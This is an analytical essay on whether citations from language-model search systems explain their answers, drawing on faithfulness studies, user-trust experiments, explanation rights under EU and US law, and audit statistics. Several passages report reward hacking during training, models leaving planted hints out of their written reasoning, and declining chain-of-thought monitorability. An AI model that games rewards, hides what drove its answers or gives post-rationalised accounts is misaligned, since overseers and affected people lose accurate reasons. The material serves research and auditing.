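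When the researchers applied the rewards from the start of training, the faithfulness score rose further, to 0.766, but accuracy was only 0.433. They describe this as reward hacking, where a model learns to earn the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Accuracy was no worse than the original agent's, so the evidence for reward hacking is that the agent didn't improve as it did when the researchers introduced the rewards later.

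None of these scores shows that a document caused an answer. The judge compares the reasoning with the documents, but an agent could summarise a page accurately and then give the answer it would have given without it. The score can also miss documents that the agent used. One version of the original agent usually searched again without writing anything about the previous results. It scored 0.363 for using retrieved documents but still answered 43.4% of questions correctly, compared with 18.1% for a model without search. It probably learned a good deal from pages it never discussed.

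VERITAS also doesn't train the agent to cite. Khan and Bhuyan note that an agent can describe its search honestly and still credit the wrong passage.

### Copying the source

Rewarding a model directly for support can teach it to copy, because a sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to be supported by it. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward for the share of supported sentences. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but the proportion of copied text in the model's answers rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of reference answers it matched fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

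Their solution gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question, and that the passages support. Across four models and five datasets, this cut the error rate of self-written sentences by 38% at the median and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. This is a real improvement for readers, but credit depends on support rather than use, so a sentence written from memory gets full credit if a passage happens to agree with it.

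Copying makes it easier to tell where an answer came from, because a long passage reproduced word for word very likely came from the document. Some systems therefore answer only with copied text. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes one that answers queries with exact extracts from an index of about 114,000 computational linguistics papers. Its best extraction model labels each token of a retrieved passage as relevant or not, so it can't produce a word that isn't in the passage.

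Answering only with quotations gives the strongest link of any of these methods. If someone changes a year in the source, a quotation of that sentence changes with it, whatever the model learned in training. But the system can't combine facts or explain them. A quotation can also mislead if the extract is too short. For example, "Bonn was the capital" is an exact quotation from a sentence that goes on to say "of West Germany until 1990".

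A model can still choose which text to quote, and choosing well turned out to be difficult. Recski and colleagues marked the relevant text in 100 passages retrieved for 20 queries, then compared it with the text that each model extracted. The best model had a word-level F1 score of 53.6, and the best large language model scored 48.7. With only 20 queries, the difference between them may not mean much, but both scores are low enough that a system could often quote irrelevant words or miss relevant ones. The best model was also trained on examples labelled by Qwen 3.6, so its choices may reflect what Qwen 3.6 tends to label as relevant.

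A quotation system also can't quote what the search doesn't find. One of the 20 queries asked when a parsing method treats two sequences as equivalent. The researchers had generated it from a paper published in 1991, but the search returned sections of four other papers. The annotators judged two of these sections relevant, and in one they marked a single sentence, 92 of about 4,700 characters. A system that extracted exactly the marked text would have given the user accurate quotations with correct citations, but no sign that the 1991 paper existed.

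## Whether a citation can count as an explanation

A system that answers only with quotations ties each answer closely to a source, but the user doesn't learn why it quoted those passages and not others. Whether that is a defect depends on what the user wants to know. A doctor who asks "Why does the answer give 5 mg?" may want evidence that 5 mg is the right dose, or she may want to know how the system came to write "5 mg".

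### The argument for accepting citations

Some researchers treat citations as explanations without much argument. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, write that language models often convey explainability through citations, which they call evidence of "the source of a system's knowledge". A fuller defence could rest on four claims:

- People who ask why an answer says something usually want grounds they can check.
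- A citation that supports the answer gives them such grounds.
- Human authors often find references after forming a view, and readers accept those references.
- Nothing better is available.

The claim about what people want is true of the doctor on most days, but it is harder to defend when an answer is wrong. If the system writes "50 mg" and the right dose is 5 mg, there are no good grounds for 50, so anyone who asks why it wrote that is asking about the system. Worledge and colleagues say that methods for generating citations "do not explain model behavior", and that they offer few ways to correct a model whose facts are wrong. A defender of citations can answer that most readers never investigate a mistake, and that an explanation should suit the people who ask for it. That seems fair, but it doesn't meet the needs of the auditor, who usually gets involved because an answer was wrong.

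A supporting citation gives grounds for believing a claim, but weaker grounds if the system went looking for agreement. Suppose each of five retrieved passages independently agrees with a claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. If someone picks one passage without knowing the answer and it agrees, the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the system instead searches all five for any passage that agrees, it finds one with probability 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997 when the claim is true and 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67 when it is false, so finding one raises the odds by a factor of only about 1.5.

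Such a passage does confirm a claim, but much less than a reader would think, so Abbas and colleagues are partly right to doubt it. The weakness matters less when the sources are good. If a true claim appears in each passage with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.01, finding the claim in a passage picked blindly multiplies the odds that it is true by 90, and finding it in one that the system searched for still multiplies them by about 20. The doctor who finds her dose in an official guideline can be fairly confident in it however the system chose the passage. That choice matters more to a reader whose answer cites an anonymous web page.

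The comparison with human authors is accurate but limited. A doctor writing a review article may have known for years that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, and look up a reference only when she reaches that sentence. Nobody thinks this is dishonest or takes the reference as an account of how she learned the fact. Her readers also have protections that a model's users lack, because reviewers who know the field will object if she ignored a large trial that found the opposite, and an editor can ask her about it. A user can question a model too, but its reply would be more generated text, which would need testing in the same way as the citation. The comparison therefore gives us good reason to accept a model's citations as references, but no reason to call them explanations, since we don't call the doctor's reference an explanation of her belief.

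### Whether anything better is available

The obvious alternative to citations is the model's own written reasoning. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text can include things that a citation can't, such as why the model searched for a particular phrase or preferred one source to another.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 was complete. Its researchers added hints about the answer to the questions they gave the models, and made some of the hints wrong on purpose. When the models used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out a hint had the same gap as a list of citations that omits a source the model used.

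*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this way of measuring faithfulness. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that checking for particular words can mislead. Its experiments used three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option the model had not originally chosen. The argument is reasonable if faithful reasoning only has to describe some of the steps the model took. But it doesn't help a reader who needs to know that the professor's supposed opinion changed the answer.

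Other researchers have altered the model's reasoning, much as ablation and substitution tests alter passages. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, to see whether the answer changed. It also cites evidence that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than ordinary ones, and that written reasoning is often unfaithful even without a planted hint.

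*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests that a model's written reasoning is more likely to be useful on tasks where the model can't reach the answer without writing out its steps, because the text then has to contain part of the work. On easier tasks, the model may still write out steps it doesn't need, but people have less reason to rely on them.

Fewer tasks now require a model to write out its steps. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In the underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra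 solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, used a different set of tasks and estimates a similar range, probably 15 to 40 minutes for tasks that Astra gets right half the time. The trend is likely to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI models with better basic training in predicting text also reason better without writing anything down.

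These tests used puzzles and mathematics, not retrieval. But deciding which of two passages to believe is probably easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model could well do it without writing out any reasoning. If so, written reasoning is least dependable for the decisions that citations leave out.

Rerunning the system with a passage deleted or altered gives better evidence than citations or written reasoning, because it doesn't depend on what the model reports about itself. A log of searches and opened pages has the same advantage, but it can't show which pages affected the answer. Developers and auditors who can rerun the system therefore have better evidence than citations, while a reader who has only the finished answer does not. The lack of alternatives gives that reader a reason to make do with citations, but it doesn't show that citations explain the answer.

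### The argument against accepting them

Opponents can start from what an explanation has to do:

- An explanation of why a model gave an answer has to identify something the answer depended on.
- Citations often fail to do this.
- Even a faithful citation leaves out the choice of search query, the ranking of results, the weighing of conflicting sources, the inference from them and the developer's instructions.

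Philosophers who side with Lehrer about the lawyer and his tarot cards object to the requirement of dependence, because they think a good reason can count without causing anything. Their examples concern what justifies a belief, so an opponent can grant them and still ask what produced the answer. The Berlin example is a harder problem for the requirement. The model would give the same answer without the passage or without the memory, so the answer seems to have depended on neither, and the requirement appears to rule out every explanation. But an auditor can still be told that the model gives this answer with or without the passage, which is true, short and useful. A citation alone would leave her thinking that the passage mattered more than it did.

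How often citations fail is less certain than opponents usually suggest. In the substitution test by Abbas and colleagues, small open models followed the altered passages for roughly nine claims in ten, and large commercial models usually follow a contradicting sentence too. A defender could say that citations are decent explanations by ordinary standards if they identify a real influence nine times out of ten.

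The problem with this defence is that a model that follows an altered passage may still have written its original answer from memory, and nobody has a good estimate of how often that happens. For large commercial models, the evidence supports neither the opponent's "often" nor the defence's "nine times out of ten". An opponent would do better to argue that a reader can't tell whether a given citation identifies an influence, which is true and nearly as damaging.

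Every explanation leaves things out, so omissions alone don't stop a citation from counting as one. A fire investigator who blames a cigarette doesn't mention the oxygen in the room, because oxygen is also present in rooms that don't burn and so doesn't help explain why this one did. In a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, though, the investigator would mention an oxygen leak first. Likewise, a citation can leave out the search query if any sensible query would have found the same page, but not if a slightly different one would have led to the opposite answer.

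On this view, an explanation is adequate if it identifies what made the model give its answer rather than the alternative the person has in mind. So the same citation can be adequate for one question and inadequate for another.

### Four cases

Suppose a user asks for the weight limit of a bridge. A 2019 survey gives 20 tonnes, a 2024 survey gives 12, and the model answers 12 and cites the 2024 survey. Anyone can check the number, and if the model took it from that survey, the citation is a good answer to "Why 12?" An engineer who remembers the older figure will ask why the answer is 12 rather than 20. The citation doesn't answer that question, because it would be the same whether the model used the 2024 survey because it was newer or because it came first in the search results.

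It would help if the model cited both surveys and added that the later one replaces the earlier. The model might have made up that reason after choosing, just as it can add a citation after answering. But the engineer would know that the surveys disagree, and she could at least check whether the reason is good.

Citations do better when a conclusion follows only from two sources together. For example, one source reports that an enzyme breaks down a drug, another reports that grapefruit juice blocks the enzyme, and the model concludes that the juice raises the drug's level in the blood. If the model hadn't already learned this, removing either source should change the answer. Citing both would then give the reader grounds for the answer and identify what it depended on, so both sides of the argument should be fairly satisfied. But a model might cite only one, since even GPT-5.2 left out some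 of the documents it needed on questions that chained several facts.

The step from the two facts to the conclusion remains unexplained, and it can fail. If another enzyme also breaks down the drug, the juice may make little difference. A reader who checks each source separately would find both accurate and might not notice that the conclusion is wrong. Stating the inference in the answer would remedy this, since it takes only one sentence and gives the reader a specific claim to dispute.

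A citation might help explain a model's answer even if the model had the answer before it searched. Suppose an agent guesses that a company was founded in 1998, searches for the company's name and "1998", and cites a page that gives that year. This is probably common, given how often the agents in *LiveBrowseComp* searched for something they had already guessed. The page could explain why the agent kept its guess, even though it didn't prompt the guess, as an experiment can explain why a scientist believes a hypothesis she thought of beforehand.

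This depends on what the agent would have done with a page that said 1989. If it would have changed its answer, the search tested the answer, and the citation identifies the evidence used in that test. If it would have kept 1998 and looked for a page that agreed, the citation explains nothing about the answer. Researchers could find out by swapping the page before the agent reads it. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* usually failed to use evidence for the right answer when a search returned it, which is not encouraging. Post-hoc citation doesn't require this experiment, because the answer is already final when the search begins.

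Citations are least adequate as explanations for recommendations and refusals that no source states. A user asks which of two laptops to buy, the sources give prices, weights and battery lives, and the model recommends the lighter one. Citations can support those facts but not the recommendation, which also depends on whether saving a kilogram matters more than saving 200 dollars. The reader can't check that trade-off by opening a source. A sentence such as "You said that you travel every week" would explain the recommendation better than links would.

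Citations can explain refusals even less well than answers, because they may suggest the wrong cause. If a developer has told a model never to give drug doses, and the model declines and links to a page about overdoses, the page gives the reader a sensible reason for the refusal, but the model would have declined whatever the page said. If the model declines because none of its passages covers the question, there is no document to cite as the cause. An auditor could detect an instruction's effect by removing it and running the model again, but the user would have to rely on the developer to disclose the instruction.

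### How readers treat citations

The argument for accepting citations assumes that readers want grounds they can check, and there is some evidence on whether they check them. In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a website that returned answers from ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five, and some who saw citations got links chosen at random from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10, and the average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

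The software found the links by searching Google for text that ChatGPT had already written. None of the links had played any part in the answers, so anyone who took them as the origin of an answer was mistaken. Participants checked links on 193 of 1,976 cited answers (about 10%), and checking meant only moving the mouse over a number to see the web address.

Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that citations increased trust "even when the citations were random", but their full results are less clear. Having a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower when the citation was random rather than relevant. That leaves a gain of about 0.13 points for random citations over none, and they don't report whether that gain differs reliably from zero.

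The 0.27 gap is hard to interpret. Someone who didn't move the mouse over a citation saw only a number such as [1], which looked the same whether the link was relevant or random. With so few checks, most of the gap probably reflects chance differences between the groups. The analysis also appears to treat ten ratings from one person as independent, which would make such differences look more reliable than they are. The same doubt applies to the overall increase in trust.

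A much larger experiment supports the overall increase. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, representative of US adults, AI-generated answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw the answers without reference links. The others saw links that were randomly chosen to be either valid or invalid (broken or made up). Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

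Links raised trust on average, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was larger for people without a college degree and for those who had never worked in a technology industry. It was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions (inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI). People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw the same answers without them, so the links prompted some checking, but evidently not enough to make the invalid links less convincing on average.

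Li and Aral also tested a general explanation of how AI search works, using the wording Google displays, and found that it had no effect on trust on average. People may care less about how a system produces its answers than about whether the answers look well sourced, although this explanation described the whole system rather than where a particular answer came from.

Real users also tended to vote for answers with more citations. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 11,650 people in 136 countries asked their own questions between March and May 2025, saw answers from two unnamed search assistants, and could vote for the better one. The researchers analysed about 12,650 votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how each feature of an answer changes its odds of winning. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which means that an answer one unit ahead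 on the study's normalised scale would win about 55% of votes against an otherwise equal answer.

For about 800 of the conversations, a language model then judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Longer answers also won more often (0.334), so users may have been responding to how thorough an answer looked.

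Experts behave differently, at least when judging answers in their own field. *SciArena* (2025) ran the same kind of contest with scientific questions and researchers as voters. The coefficient for the number of citations was only 0.039, and the voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers. They held answer length and the amount of unique content constant, and separated the number of citations from their diversity, meaning how evenly an answer draws on different sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The effects are small, but they suggest that researchers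 see repeated citations as clutter. In a separate set of 169 comparisons, experts also penalised answers whose citation marks didn't match the reference list.

We can't tell from this whether expertise makes the difference, because the researchers in these contests also had more reason to open the cited sources. Most *Search Arena* users could open them too, but they were asking about everything from sports news to recipes and hadn't been recruited to evaluate scientific writing.

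Hou and colleagues also had four open language models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. The models favoured diverse citations more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Developers often train new models on judgments like these, and a model trained this way could learn to spread its citations over many sources whether or not it used those sources.

Together, these studies suggest that most people treat a citation mainly as a sign of quality. This is the simplest explanation for why people trust invalid links as much as valid ones, and why irrelevant citations get almost as many votes as supporting ones. Researchers judging scientific answers come closer to treating citations as grounds for a claim, because they care whether the source fits it.

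None of these studies tested whether readers take a citation as the origin of an answer. Researchers could show everyone the same answer with the same supporting page, then tell half of them that the system wrote the answer from the page and the other half that it found the page afterwards. If the second group trusted the answer less, that would imply that people normally assume the source came first. Users of real products may then be making an assumption they can't check.

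## What regulators and auditors ask for, and whether citations meet it

Users of a search assistant can't find out whether a cited page produced the answer, but someone refused a loan or phone contract by an automated system may have a legal right to an explanation. Some of the relevant rules require a basis that someone can check, which a supporting citation can help provide. Others require the reasons that actually led to the decision, which a citation can't establish by itself.

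### Credit scores and the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to certain automated decisions can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". That phrase could require anything from a one-line summary to the full source code. The main authority on its meaning is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

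The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court hearing the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because the actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

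The explanation CK received didn't match the result it was meant to explain. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, mainly because the GDPR also gives people a right to contest automated decisions, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons behind them. An explanation must therefore give the reasons that were applied, and a basis that someone could check is not enough.

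The explanation also has to be intelligible, so a company can't comply by just providing a formula or describing every step of the calculation. For profiling, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a substitution test that changes facts about the person instead of facts in the passages. A citation could not tell CK, for example, that the system would have accepted her if she had lived at a different address.

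Companies often object that such information is a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that objects must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A bank might therefore be able to withhold its assistant's prompt from an applicant, but not from the regulator.

The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the same court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the right can apply even when a person signs off on the final decision. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22, which defines these decisions, so the exact scope may have changed.

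### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The suppliers must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits. Citations could help a bank's staff interpret an output, but Article 13 is about understanding the system in general. It doesn't entitle the bank's customers to an account of any particular decision.

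Article 86 does give the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when a human makes the decision. It doesn't cover a clinical assistant that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, since those fall under a different annex.

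It is less clear whether "the main elements of the decision" have to be the ones that produced it. A bank could argue that a list of the relevant facts and policy rules is enough. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, takes the opposite view and holds that the GDPR's definition of the right also applies to the AI Act. BEUC also wants EU guidelines to ensure that explanations are "meaningful, actionable" and tied to ways of obtaining redress. BEUC's reading seems better, because a person gains little from contesting elements that played no part in the decision.

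The dates changed in July 2026, when the European Union adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The amendments don't mention Article 86, whose original date was 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that obligations the amendments don't address keep their dates.

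Article 86 therefore seems to apply already, but it may have little effect for some time. The amendments delayed other provisions, including Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those provisions take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption could leave a bank's existing assistant outside Article 86 for years.

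### Credit refusals in the United States

US law has required lenders to explain refusals since long before language models existed. Commentary by the Federal Reserve (2011) summarises the duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as disclosing "the principal reasons" for denying credit. The detailed rules are in *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reissued in 2011. The reasons must be specific, and a lender can't just say that it followed its internal standards or policies, so citing a policy document without further explanation would not meet the requirement.

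The official interpretation, CFPB's *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014), adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but it must name the factor even if the connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious, as with the age of a car. A post-rationalised citation may not meet this standard, because it can support an answer without being the real reason the model gave it.

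The CFPB once applied these rules to AI explicitly. In Circular 2022-03, as summarised by the law firm Krieg DeVault, it stated that lenders using complex algorithms still had to disclose the specific principal reasons for a refusal. In a footnote, it warned that methods for explaining a model's decision afterwards only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. This is close to the problem of post-rationalised citations. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders against ticking reasons on a sample form if those weren't the real reasons.

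CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) reports that the bureau withdrew 67 documents that day and explains how lawyers can still use them in litigation. The withdrawal mainly removed the regulator's explicit warning that a complicated model doesn't excuse lenders from giving the principal reasons. Lenders still have to give them, because it didn't change the Act or Regulation B. The amendments to Regulation B that the bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned other matters, such as policies with discriminatory effects.

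### A basis that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions. The fourth is that the software must let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that fails this condition is subject to the rules for medical devices.

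FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions. This non-binding guidance is dated 29 January and replaces a version issued three weeks earlier. Of all these rules, the fourth condition is the most favourable to citations. The FDA wants the doctor to be able to identify the sources, such as a clinical guideline with its date or version. A footnote recommends displaying the source of drug information prominently, and suggests that software that warns about drug interactions link directly to an up-to-date database.

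The FDA also recommends much more than links. Developers should describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, which data they relied on, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should flag missing patient information. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure identifies the guidelines it follows and describes how the patient's details match their criteria. In another, software that ranks cancer drugs provides the full studies, summarizes how strong each one is, and explains how it selected them. In a retrieval system, such an explanation could reveal whether the system had selected only studies that agreed with an answer it already had.

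The condition is mostly about a basis that a doctor can check, although some of the guidance could be read as a request for the model's real reasons. For example, the FDA recommends identifying "the inputs used to generate the recommendations", and a post-rationalised citation would get those wrong. But the aim of the condition is that doctors rely on their own judgment, and a doctor who has read a current guideline and her patient's test results can judge the recommendation without knowing whether the model used the guideline. The FDA also recommends that the inputs shouldn't omit material information, so the software should still show her if another guideline disagrees.

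A doctor also needs time to check. The FDA thinks software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, partly because people under time pressure rely too much on automated suggestions. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) objects that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical, and criticises the lack of guidance on AI and on tools for consumers. The FDA does say that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device, so the exemption doesn't cover a chatbot that advises patients, however good its citations are.

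The condition concerns what the software enables doctors to do, which may differ from what they actually do. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked the links on only about 10% of cited answers. The participants weren't doctors treating patients, but a hospital shouldn't assume that its staff open every link. The FDA notes that developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design meets the condition.

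### NIST's two separate principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8312) in 2021 as voluntary guidance for AI systems in general. Under its "explanation" principle, a system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs, which a supporting citation does. Under its "explanation accuracy" principle, the system should give an explanation that "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" or accurately reflects the system's process. A citation does this only if the source influenced the answer, so the same citation can satisfy one principle and fail the other.

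### Ordinary search answers

The GDPR right, Article 86 and Regulation B apply only to decisions about a particular person, and the FDA's condition applies only to recommendations about a patient's care. Someone who asks a search assistant for the capital of Germany or the weight limit of a bridge has no right under any of them to learn why it gave its answer. Nor does someone who asks whether she would probably qualify for a mortgage, unless a lender uses the answer to decide. These limits are reasonable because the duties exist to protect people from harmful decisions, but they mean that the law doesn't require explanations for most cited answers.

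The amended AI Act gives the EU's AI Office new powers over systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and over AI in very large search engines. The office can order a company to provide access to a system and explain it, appoint outside auditors, and fine the company for giving the office misleading answers. These powers exist to enforce the Act, which doesn't require an ordinary search answer to have faithful citations. But they could allow tests of some of these products that an outside researcher can't run.

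None of these rules mentions citations written by a language model, so we can only infer how they would apply. The FDA comes closest to accepting such citations, because it treats a clearly identified source as part of an adequate basis. The Court of Justice and the withdrawn CFPB circular both require an explanation to match what the system did, so they come closest to rejecting them. Saxena and colleagues' advice to use post-hoc citation in healthcare and law would therefore suit a doctor's software better than a lender's refusal letters.

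### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's AI assistant reads a loan application and the bank's lending policy, then recommends refusal. It cites section 4 of the policy, which requires staff to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. The applicant's come to 43%. Anyone can check both figures, and the refusal follows from them.

An auditor reruns the application with one fact changed at a time. When she lowers the debt payments to 30% of income, the assistant still recommends refusal, but now cites a section on unstable income. When she returns the debt payments to 43% and changes the applicant's time in the job from five months to five years, the assistant recommends approval, even though section 4 forbids it. The recommendation depended on the length of employment, and the debt rule made no difference.

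| Rule | What the citation provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), if the refusal is automated | A rule that would justify the refusal | That a longer time in the job would have changed the result |
| AI Act Article 13, from December 2027 | Help for bank staff in interpreting the output | A warning that the assistant can cite a rule it didn't apply |
| AI Act Article 86, if it covers the system | Possibly one element of the decision | The assistant's role, and the element that mattered most |
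| Regulation B | Not enough, because a lender can't just refer to its policy | The principal reason, which is the length of employment |
| NIST's explanation accuracy | Nothing, because the cited rule made no difference | An accurate account of why the assistant recommended refusal |

A wrong explanation can harm the applicant even if the refusal was correct under the bank's policy. Suppose the letter blames her debts, but the bank refused her because she hadn't been in her job long enough. She may spend a year paying them off, apply again after changing jobs, and be refused again. If the letter had given the real reason, she would have known to stay in her job.

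In a clinical version of the case, the assistant recommends half the usual dose of a drug for a patient whose lab results show poor kidney function, and it cites a hospital guideline for such patients. Reruns show that it halved the dose because of the patient's age. The doctor still has a good basis for the half dose, so the citation meets much of the FDA's condition, though the hospital would also need the description of the algorithm and the results of its tests. The real reason matters more for the next elderly patient, whose kidneys may be healthy. An auditor at the hospital would want to know it, even though this doctor could treat her patient safely without it.

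### How to audit a system's citations

No single test covers everything that these rules ask for. A reasonable audit would have these steps:

1. Save the prompt, the passages, the search settings and the model version for a random sample of answers, because nobody can rerun an answer without them.
2. Check whether each cited passage supports its claim and concerns the right person, drug or product.
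3. Ask the same questions without documents, to find out which answers the model can give from memory.
4. Run a planting test, with a control that leaves out the planted words.
5. Run a substitution test that replaces the fact in every passage and title, using both small and large changes.
6. Delete each cited passage, first alone and then together with any passages that repeat it.
7. If the system helps to decide about people, change the facts about the person one at a time.

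The last step is easy to forget because the published citation tests alter documents. An auditor who edited only the bank's lending policy would have learned how the assistant responds to it, but not that the applicant's time in her job decided the outcome.

The results need intervals. In the substitution test by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B kept its original value in 35 of 426 claims, or 8.2%. They used the Wilson interval, which works well for small proportions:

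[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

A rate of 35 in 426 claims has a 95% confidence interval of 6.0% to 11.2%. Estimating a rate near 8% to within 2 percentage points would take about 700 claims. A small audit that finds nothing wrong can be very misleading, because even if none of 50 claims fails a test, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

The interval accounts only for chance in which claims were sampled. It leaves out the roughly one-fifth of cases that Abbas and colleagues discarded as undecided. Counting all of those as coming from memory would raise the rate from 8.2% to about 27%, and counting none of them would lower it to about 7%. They also drew only one false value per claim for each size of change (small, default or large), so the interval doesn't reflect how much the result depends on which value they drew. An audit should report how many cases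 it discarded and repeat the test with several false values for each size of change.

Automatic scoring adds some errors. The software once counted "1982" as present because it appeared inside "1982-83", and it sometimes split 4,000 at the comma. Removing all such claims only changed the rate from 8.2% to 8.0%.

In the planting test, one answer could contain up to seven claims, all from the same question and passages, so the claims weren't independent. Khan and Bhuyan therefore resampled whole questions 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting rates. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, this gave a range of 10.4% to 17.8% around the measured rate of 14.0%. They also wrote down their main outcome and planned comparisons before scoring anything. Auditors should do the same, especially when the company whose system they are testing pays for the audit.

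A rate describes the system, so the applicant can't learn from it whether her own refusal was one of the faulty ones. The rights under the GDPR and Regulation B concern individual decisions, and to check hers the bank has to rerun her application.

### When flagging a single citation pays

Since rerunning every answer is expensive, an auditor might prefer software that flags suspicious citations for a person to check. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a missed memory-based claim cost c units. If a flag is correct with probability p, called its precision, it saves c with probability p and wastes 1 with probability 1 − p. The expected gain is

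pc − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1.

Flagging has a net benefit only if its precision, p, is greater than 1 / (1 + c), where c is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The best precision that Abbas and colleagues measured was 0.45, excluding one result based on four flags. At that precision, 100 flags would catch 45 memory-based claims and raise 55 false alarms. If the two errors are equally bad, that is a net loss of 10 units, where one unit is the harm of one false alarm. If a miss were three times as bad, the same flags would gain 3 × 45 − 55 = 80 units.

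| What the auditor flags | Precision | How many times worse than a false alarm a miss must be |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim (Qwen2.5-7B) | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 11.2 |
| Claims whose value the model can give without documents (Qwen2.5-7B) | 13.2% (29 of 220) | 6.6 |
| Claims chosen by the detector, at its best | 45% | 1.2 |

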